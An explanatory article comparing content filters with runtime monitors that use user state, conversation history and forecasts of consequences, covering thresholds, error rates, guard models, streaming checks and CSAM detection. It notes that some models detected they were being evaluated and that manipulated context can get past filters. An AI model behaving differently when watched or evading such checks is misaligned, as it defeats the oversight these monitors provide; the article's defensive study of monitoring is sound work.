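# Runtime monitoring of AI outputs, user state and consequences compared with content filtering

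## Outputs, user state and consequences

A runtime monitor watches an AI while people use it and can raise an alarm or step in. The most familiar kind is the content filter, which looks only at a piece of text or an image and decides whether it breaks a written policy, such as a ban on threats. Broader monitors also use facts about the user or a forecast of what will happen next. Much of the work on them concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software for users, and chatbots that talk with people in distress.

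*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes a hypothetical case that a content filter would let through. A child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. The child puts a metal one in the microwave, where it can spark and start a fire. No sentence in the exchange breaks a rule, and a filter strict enough to catch the word "bowl" would block many harmless recipes. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that the chatbot instead tell the child to take a microwave-safe bowl.

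The chatbot's advice is an output, which is anything an AI produces, including text and actions such as making a purchase or changing a file. The child's age and ignorance about metal in microwaves are part of the user state, the facts about a person that change how an output affects them. User state also includes distress, intent and mistaken beliefs. A fire would be a consequence, a change in the person or the world that results from an output. The request, advice, choice of bowl and button press together form a trajectory, the sequence of messages, actions and events over one or more conversations.

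The chatbot's output leads to a fire only if a person decides to act on it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about an AI that advises a driver, who moves the car in response to the advice. Forecasting the consequences of a conversation therefore largely means forecasting what a person will do, and Bajcsy and Fisac assume that the AI has no direct access to what that person believes or intends.

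Some of the danger is visible in text. Bajcsy and Fisac gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, a conversation in which a user whose parents are out asks how to make popcorn. The assistant recommends covering a bowl with a plate and microwaving it for four minutes. When they asked whether the user might have come to harm, GPT-4 replied that the bowl or plate might not be microwave-safe, that steam could build up under the plate, and that four minutes might be too long. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal, and their prompt had already raised the possibility of harm. GPT-4 also drew no conclusion from the parents' absence, the only clue to the user's state, and it had no information about what the bowl was made of.

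A monitor can be designed to check whether a text is allowed, whether it suits the person reading it, or what it will lead to. The first check requires only the text and the written policy, and "take a bowl" passes it. The second requires an estimate of who is reading, since the same advice is harmless to a cook and risky for a small child alone at home. The third requires predicting which bowl the child will pick up and what the microwave will do to it.

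If a monitor could predict the consequences of an output perfectly, much of the other checking would be unnecessary. Nobody can predict that well, so simpler checks remain useful, and a company may want to ban some text regardless of its consequences. Assessing the user's state has its own difficulties. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that offers calming techniques in a clinic waiting room and makes a distressed person feel worse by giving generic advice. The paper also stresses that a conversation can gradually become harmful even when each reply is acceptable on its own. A monitor that checks one reply at a time cannot detect this.

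### Training, testing and monitoring

Developers have other ways to deal with the metal bowl problem. They can train the chatbot until it usually specifies a microwave-safe bowl, for instance by having people rate its answers and adjusting the model towards the answers those people prefer. Before release, they can also test how it tends to behave by hiring people to pose as children and try to draw out bad advice, which is called red-teaming. A runtime monitor can check the chatbot's answers to this child as it produces them, without changing the model.

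The case for adding a monitor rests on gaps in training and testing. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that training examples cover only a sparse sample of an almost unlimited range of interactions, so training can make bad behaviour rarer but can't rule it out. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that an AI may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. These are good reasons to monitor a system in use, but only measurement can show whether a particular monitor catches what the tests missed.

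Developers can use both runtime monitoring and content filtering. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy called "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one layer does less damage.

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, to mean any measurement after release, including field studies and incident tracking. Field study results that arrive three months later may improve the next version of the chatbot, but they come too late to help the child at the microwave.

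### Scores, thresholds and errors

Whichever question they address, many monitors end by using a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to give each case a score. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. The action taken after the alarm, such as rewriting the reply or notifying a parent, is the intervention.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind for large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. In one experiment, a second model processed the conversation so far at every turn and estimated the probability that the conversation was safe. The monitor raised an alarm the first time this estimate fell below the threshold. Roboticists use much the same construction. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines a runtime monitor as a function that turns a robot's observations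 and actions so far into a single number, with an alarm when the number first exceeds a threshold.

A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real case. Suppose 100 children ask a chatbot about heating food, and 10 of them are about to use a metal bowl. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal bowl (real cases) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe bowl (harmless cases) | 9 | 81 | 90 |
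| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Suppose a monitor checks 100 items, 10 of which are real cases, and it flags 8 of the real cases and 9 of the 90 harmless items. The base rate, the share of monitored items that are real cases, is 10%. Recall, the share of real cases that the monitor flags, is 80%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 10%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real cases, is 8 of 17, or 47%.

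The false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags, is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 10%, but more than half of the alarms are false. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are false grows as real cases become rarer. If only 1 child in 1,000 reached for a metal bowl, then in 100,000 conversations the monitor would catch 80 of the 100 real cases and flag 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct.

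A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that replays an AI agent's steps and raises an alarm when, for example, the agent gets stuck in a loop. At a strict threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, with a precision of 86.4%. The paper recommends the strict threshold for automatic interventions such as resetting the agent, where a false alarm would be harmful, and the looser one for alerting a human operator. The 86.4% should be compared with the base rate of failure, because if 85 of every 100 runs failed, a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have a precision of 85%.

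Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold by first deciding how many false alarms they will tolerate. They collect conversations with known labels and choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where *R* is the false-alarm rate on *n* safe conversations and *ε* is the tolerated rate. With 99 safe conversations and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold may flag at most 9 of them. The small correction for sample size keeps the expected false-alarm rate on new conversations within the tolerance. This holds on average over possible samples, and it depends on later conversations resembling those in the sample. A threshold set on adults' conversations carries no such promise for children.

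A carefully chosen threshold also cannot make up for a poor score. When Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard, Meta's guard model (a language model trained or instructed to filter content), recall stayed below 80% on conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful replies. On a different collection of harmful text, a classifier trained on that collection reached nearly 100%. The two data sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but Schirmer and colleagues reasonably conclude that a monitor can only be as good as the signal it receives. They also measured delay, since an alarm is much less useful once the harmful reply is complete.

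All of these measures require someone to know which cases were real, so a log of alarms is not enough. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safety system for AI agents, notes that the rates at which the system allows and blocks requests are not error rates, because calculating error rates requires labeled examples or an independent review. A reviewer checking a filter can usually read the text and apply the policy, but in the microwave case the reviewer would have to find out which bowl the child used.

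### An unsettled vocabulary

Rao and colleagues call the field's common terminology "nascent", and other papers do use "guardrail" in different ways. Ramnauth and colleagues apply it to training, prompting and the moderation of finished text. Pandya and colleagues reserve it for mechanisms that operate once a model is in use. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "guardrail models" to mean models that moderate inputs and outputs, which makes guardrails and moderation nearly the same thing.

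"Observability" has an even looser meaning. Microsoft uses it for the whole life of an AI application, from the choice of a model to alerts on live traffic, and its built-in checks range from hateful content to whether an agent called its tools correctly. Datadog's *Managed Evaluations*, part of its LLM Observability product, supports two checks on text, one for sensitive information and one for replies in a different language from the user's message. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, use the term to mean watching for patterns across many uses, such as the same narrative structure appearing in unrelated tasks throughout an organisation. They expressly rule out classifying individual outputs or inferring users' intentions.

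Judging by their makers' descriptions, many products sold as behaviour monitors classify text. Family Zone advertises *Linewize Monitor*, its service for schools, as "advanced behavioral technology" that can find children at risk. The product mainly monitors typing. Linewize says it assesses the risk in everything a student types in documents, web chat and social media, and that human moderators review the more serious alerts. This may well be useful to a school, but a buyer can learn little from the name about what the system can detect.

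The information a system uses and what its score measures are more reliable guides to its type than its name, though the two can point to different categories. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the health company Verily that identifies mental health crises in written conversations. The tool is called a filter and works from text, but it assesses the user's state. Schirmer and colleagues combine filtering and monitoring in another way, by applying Llama Guard, a content filter, repeatedly to a growing conversation.

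With agents, the missing information often concerns the action itself. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that a general-purpose guard model judges a command to erase a computer's files by the surrounding text, when what matters is that the deletion can't be undone. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) shows that a check on actions can also miss problems, using scripted workflows for handling an incident. One monitor checked the order of the steps, including whether a report had a current approval before it was sent. Another received only the report's text and destination. The text monitor missed reports with no approval or an out-of-date one, and the step monitor missed a report whose contents did not match its classification. The combined design ran both monitors in parallel and blocked a report if either rejected it. The workflows involved no language model, and the test used a single fixed phrase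 in place of a content rule, so it gives no error rates for real use.

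## How content filters decide

Content filters for AI come from social media moderation, where companies had more posts than people could read. Some of the test data still comes from social media. According to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a data sheet on OpenAI's free moderation model, the company tested the model on tweets, Reddit comments and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Developers now use the model to check conversations with chatbots.

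### One message through a filter

A content filter applies a written policy that sorts forbidden or sensitive content into categories. OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* lists 13 of them, including "illicit", which covers advice on illegal acts and has "how to shoplift" as its example. The category can depend on who is targeted. Abuse of people for their religion counts as "hate", but abuse of chess players counts as "harassment" because they are not a protected group.

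The shop can check the message before the chatbot answers, the answer before the customer sees it, or both. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT's image generator, blocking requests that break its policy and checking finished images before showing them. An input check stops a forbidden request early, but it can also block a request that the chatbot would have handled well. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, found that public test sets differ more in which requests they label unsafe than in which replies. They suggest that some of the sets' builders trusted the chatbot to answer borderline requests safely, while others preferred to block them in advance.

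The filter gives the message a score in each category. OpenAI's scores run from 0 to 1 and express the model's confidence that the content belongs there. In the guide's worked example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which triggers a flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which does not. If *x* is the text or image and $g_c(x)$ is its score in category *c*, the filter flags *x* when

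$$g_c(x) \ge \tau_c \quad \text{for at least one category } c,$$

where $\tau_c$ is the threshold for that category. The score measures confidence and not severity, so an unmistakable scuffle could score higher than a blurred massacre. Developers can set their own thresholds, though OpenAI warns that they may have to recalibrate them when it updates the model. A score of 0 can also mean that no check took place. The model covers harassment, hate and illicit advice only in text, and it returns 0 in those categories for any picture sent without words.

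The shop still has to decide what to do with a flag. It can block the message, show a warning, queue the case for a person to review or, after repeated flags, restrict the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not automatic decisions to block. The model may flag even a refusal that discusses the harmful subject, so a shop that blocked every flagged reply might replace "I can't help with stealing" with an error message.

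### From fingerprints to guard models

The simplest filters look for copies of known material. Software reduces an image to a short fingerprint, or perceptual hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of images that people have already reviewed. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* explains that an image can still match after being resized or compressed. But matching cannot recognise a new image, and it is little use for conversation, because people rarely repeat forbidden text word for word.

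A trained classifier can score new content. Developers label thousands of examples under their policy and adjust the classifier until its scores match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the policy is never an input. The classifier has to infer the rule from the examples, and developers have to retrain it when the rule changes. The advantage is that the filter runs quickly and takes little compute.

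Accuracy varies a good deal by category. OpenAI's data sheet reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The moderation model scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.841 for self-harm, but only 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. In every category that the policy subdivides, the narrower category scored lower than the broad one. This may be partly because narrower categories are rarer, since precision falls as the base rate falls. The figures date from the model's release in September 2024.

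Guard models take the conversation and a description of the policy as input and generate a verdict. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest guard model. It has 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), accepts text and images, and can run on a single graphics processor. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, publishes results from an in-house test on chatbot replies. In English, the model caught 69% of the harmful replies, with a false-alarm rate of 11%. In seven other languages, the false-alarm rate was lower, at 3%, but the model caught only 43% of the harmful replies.

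Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese developer Qwen, adds a "controversial" label to the usual "safe" and "unsafe". Zhao and colleagues trained stricter and looser models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then gave the new label to texts on which the models disagreed. A developer can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe.

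The report measures accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The invented monitor for metal bowls has a precision of 47% and a recall of 80%, which gives it an F1 score of 59%. If only 1 case in 1,000 were real, its F1 score would fall below 2%. A high F1 score on a test set full of harmful messages is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter will perform in ordinary use, where harmful messages are rare.

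F1 scores also depend on whose policy supplied the labels. On a test set with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 90.0 on English requests, using whichever mode did better on each set. With either mode fixed throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival called PolyGuard. The choice of mode hardly matters for replies, where strict mode alone averages 83.6, against 79.9 for the best rival.

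OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input each time it runs. A gaming forum can supply a rule against discussing cheats, and a review site can supply one against fake reviews, and neither has to train a model. The model reasons in writing before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested it by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. The larger version scored 46.3% and GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 43.2%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would score about 47%.

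Two public test sets allow a rough comparison of the guard models. OpenAI released one, a moderation set, in 2022. The other, ToxicChat, consists of questions that people asked an open-source chatbot. In this table, the results for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard come from Zhao and colleagues, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Model | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.5 | 51.3 |
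| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 79.8 | 81.0 |

OpenAI had an advantage on its own set because it could supply the policies it uses itself. Even so, a model given the rule at run time comes close to one trained on more than a million labelled examples. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything.

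The designs can be combined. For self-harm and biology, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier tuned for high recall, then sends what it flags to Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based. Sometimes the slower check runs alongside the conversation so the user does not have to wait. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

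### Checking a reply as it appears

Chatbots usually display a reply while they are still generating it, which leaves little time to check it. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores for a streamed reply only once the reply is complete, so a developer who uses it must either hold the text back until then or show it unchecked.

Zhao and colleagues built a version of Qwen3Guard that scores each token, a word or part of a word, as it arrives. It raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row, so that a single odd score doesn't trigger it. Streaming lowered F1 by about two points on average. The researchers also asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 replies, and in nearly 86% of cases the first flagged token fell within that sentence. When a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, detection was harder, and Qwen3Guard caught the unsafe content within 128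 tokens in about 67% of cases.

To train such a filter, someone has to decide at which token a reply becomes unsafe. Zhao and colleagues cut unsafe replies short at successive tokens and had several language models finish them. If at least 85% of the endings were unsafe or controversial, another model judged the unfinished text without an added ending, because a language model can add a harmful ending to a harmless beginning. The token counted as unsafe only if both tests agreed.

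*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a rival filter, StreamGuard, that tries to forecast harm while the reply is being generated. Qwen3Guard scores the possible continuations, so StreamGuard forecasts what the text will contain, not what a reader will do after reading it.

If an alarm stops a reply mid-sentence, the user is left with an incomplete answer. Zhao and colleagues kept a buffer of 40 tokens and had the chatbot back up and retry, up to five times, whenever Qwen3Guard raised an alarm. The share of safe replies to harmful requests, as judged by a larger Qwen model, rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. This added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 101 when the chatbot reasoned before answering.

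### Adding the conversation

"How do I do it without anyone noticing?" is a different request after "how to shoplift" than after a question about planning a surprise party. A filter that receives only the latest message *x* computes *g*(*x*), so it has to give the question the same score in both conversations. A filter that also receives the recent history *h* computes *g*(*x*, *h*) and can score the question differently in each. Qwen3Guard receives the conversation this way but is instructed to classify only the last message or reply.

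The history lets the filter work out what "it" refers to and recognise a request that someone has spread over several messages. It may also contain facts that users have mentioned about themselves. But it holds nothing from earlier conversations unless the developer includes them, and users can write whatever they like in it. Zhao and colleagues list manipulated context among the ways people may get past their filter. A filter that judges only the last reply can also miss the gradual drift into harm that Ramnauth and colleagues describe.

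### What a narrow check makes possible

A filter that checks only content doesn't require any judgement about the user. A shop using one can recognise a request for advice on theft without estimating the customer's age, state of mind or motives, or keeping a file on them. It can publish the rule, and a customer who disagrees with a decision can compare the message with the rule's wording. Auditors can run the same texts through the filter again and count its errors.

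Developers using gpt-oss-safeguard can also read the model's reasoning for a verdict, which helps them find ambiguous passages in a policy. The reasoning is weaker evidence of why the model reached that verdict. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied.

Applying one rule to everyone does not ensure equal treatment either, because labelled examples reflect the prejudices of the people who wrote and labelled them. OpenAI found that its moderation models could treat a sentence as hateful because of the group it mentioned. To counter this, the company generated sentences from templates, filling some with a demographic group and others with an object such as a "black blanket". Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier model's score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on the scale used in the data sheet.

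### Material that is harmful whoever receives it

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case in which a filter can decide from content alone. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that possessing such images is a crime in most of the world and that each viewing victimises the child again. Information about the viewer's distress or intentions would not improve the decision. Even investigators who view the material lawfully risk their mental health when they see large amounts of it.

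Companies combine two of the designs. Matching finds known images, using tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and lists from bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Classifiers look for new images, including AI-generated ones. In November 2026 OpenAI released such a classifier, free to approved organisations. Applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) from ROOST, a group that makes open safety tools.

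The evidence on the new classifier is mixed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would make each flag about twice as likely to be correct. Reviewers at fal, which tried the classifier early, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.

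OpenAI also published recall by race, which Rodriguez and colleagues call a first for the field. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children or adults, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. This is a serious detection failure, but nobody disputes what should happen to the missed images. Because the rule is fixed, outsiders can measure the gap and press OpenAI to close it. Developers of other such classifiers have not published comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether theirs do better.

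Once a reviewer has confirmed an image, there is little left to decide. OpenAI says it reports all instances to NCMEC and immediately bans the accounts involved. Its response to attempts to find such material escalates in steps. Newsroom America describes new ChatGPT warnings that point people towards help, along with removal of the conversation and a 24-hour pause. It says continued attempts can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

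### One question from three people

A novelist, a nurse and a person in crisis might each ask a chatbot the same question about overdoses. A filter can easily detect the subject, but the nurse may need a precise clinical answer, the novelist needs a believable scene with no usable detail, and the person in crisis needs support and no information they could use to harm themselves.

Qwen3Guard labels a message "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on context, as with a question that either a nurse or a person in crisis might ask. The label doesn't identify which of them is asking. Strict mode treats controversial messages as unsafe, so the chatbot turns the nurse away, while loose mode treats them as safe, so it may answer the person in crisis.

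Finer categories help when the text contains more information. OpenAI's moderation policy separates requests for self-harm instructions from statements by people who intend to harm themselves, so a message that mentions such a plan can lead to a different reply. Safety Reasoner goes further and sorts the chatbot's outputs into a detailed set of categories to determine how best to respond. A company could also give all three people the same cautious answer, with general safety information and a crisis line number. The nurse would have to look elsewhere for the clinical details, but the company would not have to guess who was asking. To give the nurse a fuller answer, the company needs some sign of who is asking, because a filter that receives the same question and history from all three will give them the same score.

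## Whether text alone can settle what is harmful

The overdose question from the nurse, the novelist and the person in crisis is one case of a general argument for monitoring more than content. The argument has five steps:

1. Harm lies in what happens to people.
2. The same output has different effects on people in different states.
3. A rule whose only input is the text must treat identical texts alike.
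4. Such a rule must therefore sometimes fail one group or the other.
5. Some harm also builds up from messages that are each acceptable.

The third step is a matter of logic, but people can reasonably dispute the others. Even if all five steps hold, they show only that a filter will make mistakes. Measurements are needed to tell whether a monitor with more information would make fewer or less serious mistakes.

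### Harm and the people it reaches

Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, which they separate from values. An AI should serve a person's values as well as it can, but it must never violate a need, for instance by leading someone into bodily harm or irreparable financial loss. Under this definition, no sentence is unsafe in itself. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that must keep a customer's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. An identically worded order could be trivial for one customer but push another below that line.

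Some outputs, such as images of child abuse, are wrong for everyone. They fit the idea that harm is what happens to people, but they are harmful whatever the viewer's state, so a filter is the right tool. A company may also ban some text, such as racist jokes, whatever its consequences. The argument for monitoring user state applies to the remaining outputs, whose effect depends on who receives them.

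*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) calls a reply "user-specific unsafe" if it is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much an answer's safety depends on the user. Professionals with experience in health care or finance invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that contained no information about the client. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both for a generic user and for a particular client. The same answers scored about 5 for a generic user and about 3 for the most vulnerable clients. For the least vulnerable clients, financial advice scored up to a point higher than for a generic user, so knowing more about a person can also justify a fuller answer.

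The clients were imaginary, and no expert checked the ratings. A model told that a client is isolated and in debt may rate almost any advice as less safe. The experiment therefore shows that safety ratings change with the user, which is weaker evidence than showing that outcomes change.

### Facts outside the text

Two people who send the same message have rarely had the same conversation. A nurse, for example, may have mentioned her ward three messages earlier. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of an online gaming platform, groups chat messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines because the same message can be harmless or part of an attempt to groom a child. Giving the filter the whole conversation is therefore a good answer to much of the argument that text alone cannot settle what is harmful.

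In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. Ratings for the most vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. Facts that professionals considered most relevant did not help significantly more than facts that users said they would be most likely to mention. The experiment tested chatbots, not filters, but a filter would have had the same few facts.

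The facts missing from a text filter's input can be ones that words could express. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) built 195 everyday conversations in which earlier messages or photos make a later request risky. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a board and later wants to cut tomatoes on it. When the researchers removed the photos, the share of conversations handled safely fell for all 16 models tested, by as much as 41 percentage points. When they replaced the photos with written descriptions, 14 of the 16 did better than they had with the photos. Text was enough once someone had written down the relevant facts, so a text filter's main handicap is the absence of those facts from its input.

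### Ten thousand people, one message

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people send the same message and 20 of them are at risk. Refusing someone who is not at risk does 1 unit of harm, and giving a harmful answer to someone at risk does *L* units. A filter that receives only the message can either answer everyone or refuse everyone. A monitor with a signal of user state can refuse only the people it flags. If its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, it flags 16 of the 20 people at risk and 499 of the other 9,980.

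| Policy | Wrongful refusals | Harmful answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 20 | 20*L* |
| Refuse everyone | 9,980 | 0 | 9,980 |
| Refuse those flagged | 499 | 4 | 499 + 4*L* |

Using the signal is the cheapest policy when

$$499 + 4L < 20L \quad\text{and}\quad 499 + 4L < 9{,}980,$$

which means when *L* is between about 31 and 2,370. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, answering everyone costs 2,000, refusing everyone costs 9,980 and using the signal costs 899. Below 31, the harm is too mild to justify 499 wrongful refusals, and the company should answer everyone. Above 2,370, the four harmful answers that the monitor lets through cost more than the 9,481 wrongful refusals it avoids, and the company should refuse everyone. Outside that range the signal adds nothing, and a company that acted on it would do worse than with a blunt rule.

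Only 16 of the signal's 515 alarms, about 3%, are correct. The signal can still be worth using for refusing requests, because a wrongful refusal does little harm in this example, but its alarms would be a poor reason to call the police.

For a signal with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, and a base rate *p*, the range is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{rp} < L < \frac{(1-f)(1-p)}{(1-r)p}.$$

The range exists only if *r* is greater than *f*, so the signal must flag people at risk more often than it flags others. A filter cannot do this when the messages are identical, even if it refuses some at random. A signal that beats chance may still not be useful. With a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the range shrinks to between about 200 and 798. If *L* is 100, acting on this weaker signal gives a total loss of 2,996, about 50% more than ignoring it and answering everyone.

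An unreliable guess about the user can therefore be worse than a blunt rule. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that stored personal information can lead a chatbot to read a harmful request as legitimate. False alarms also take up people's time. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, researchers at first sent a conversation to clinicians if a language model flagged it in at least one of four runs. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so the researchers required three runs out of four for a later batch.

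The calculation also leaves out any harm from refusing a person at risk. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusal is not always safe, and a bare refusal could leave someone in crisis worse off. If a refusal does harm *R*, the limits of 31 and 2,370 apply to *L* − *R* instead of *L*. When a refusal does nearly as much harm as the harmful answer, even a very accurate signal helps little unless it leads to something better than a refusal.

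A company can also choose from more than two replies. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studies how people with benign or malicious motives perceive responses ranging from flat refusal to partial compliance. Suppose a cautious answer causes a loss of 0.04 for each harmless person and prevents 80% of the harm. Sending it to everyone gives a total loss of 399 + 4*L*, which is less than the loss from using the signal at any value of *L*. The cautious answer still fails both groups a little, as expected from the fourth step, but a developer should compare a proposed monitor with the best single reply and not only with the two extremes.

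### Harm that builds up

A filter can score every message below its threshold while the conversation as a whole causes harm. Law and social work already recognise harm of this kind. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, note that coercive control, a form of domestic abuse, becomes a crime in England and Wales when the behaviour is repeated or continuous. They also cite a Home Office analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six of the reviews, practitioners thought they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

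The evidence about chatbots is less direct. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, argue that repeated emotional reinforcement can deepen distress even when no message is toxic. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use of companion chatbots, but cautions that the accounts do not establish causation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) collects 229 conversations in which the chatbot began acceptably and broke one of the study's rules only in a later reply. Harm that appears late has not necessarily built up over the conversation, though, and if the later reply breaks a rule by itself, a filter that checks every reply can catch it.

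*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looks for patterns across successive chatbot replies in a conversation. Risk factors tended to recur in the next reply, and they appeared together in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as their overall rates would predict. The paper treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of psychological harm. Its results support counting weak warnings over time, although a reply that triggers a warning is not necessarily one that a content filter would allow.

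### The same data, by message and by conversation

Few published studies have tested message-level and conversation-level detection on the same data, and the largest of them concerns conversations between people. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,312 segments of Chinese group chats from 1,406 users, sorted into six categories of suicide risk. The researchers gave models either the whole segment or only the message that had aroused suspicion. Context helped most models that worked from instructions and a few examples, but usually by only a few points, and GLM-5.1 did slightly better without it. All seven models that the researchers trained on the task did worse without context, losing 2.8 to 9.3 points of F1.

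The design favours context in two ways. Annotators chose the labels after reading the surrounding chat, and the segments include messages sent after the suspicious one, which a real-time monitor would not have. When the researchers revealed each chat gradually, models recognised most suicide attempts only after receiving most of the conversation.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calling the Bluff*, wrote 60 pairs of dialogues that end with the same message. The earlier messages show the speaker reporting or opposing something harmful in one dialogue, and endorsing it or recruiting for it in the other. A classifier that receives only the last message cannot get both right. Even with the full dialogue, the small classifiers tested got both right in at most 2 of the 60 pairs, and they flagged 55% to 72% of the harmless dialogues. Yu and colleagues chose the labels themselves, without independent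 review. Even so, the result shows that supplying the conversation does not guarantee that a classifier will use it.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) makes a smaller change, testing guardrails first on the request alone and then on the request with the chatbot's reply. It uses professional rules for lawyers, including those of the American Bar Association. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail did modestly better on the second test, but that test left out requests the chatbot had refused, so the two sets of cases are not identical.

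| Detector | Material | Message alone | With more of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Wang and colleagues) | Group chats | F1 69.2 | F1 72.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained on the task (Wang and colleagues) | Group chats | F1 74.4 | F1 83.2 |
| Small classifiers (Yu and colleagues) | 60 matched pairs | 0 pairs right | 0 to 2 pairs right |
| Bedrock Guardrail (*Poly-Guard*) | Bar association rules | F1 42.1 | F1 46.6 |

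Much larger gaps appear in artificial data. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) used 240 test conversations generated from templates. A language model that read the full transcript separated harmful from harmless conversations perfectly, while a score for topic drift at single turns did little better than chance.

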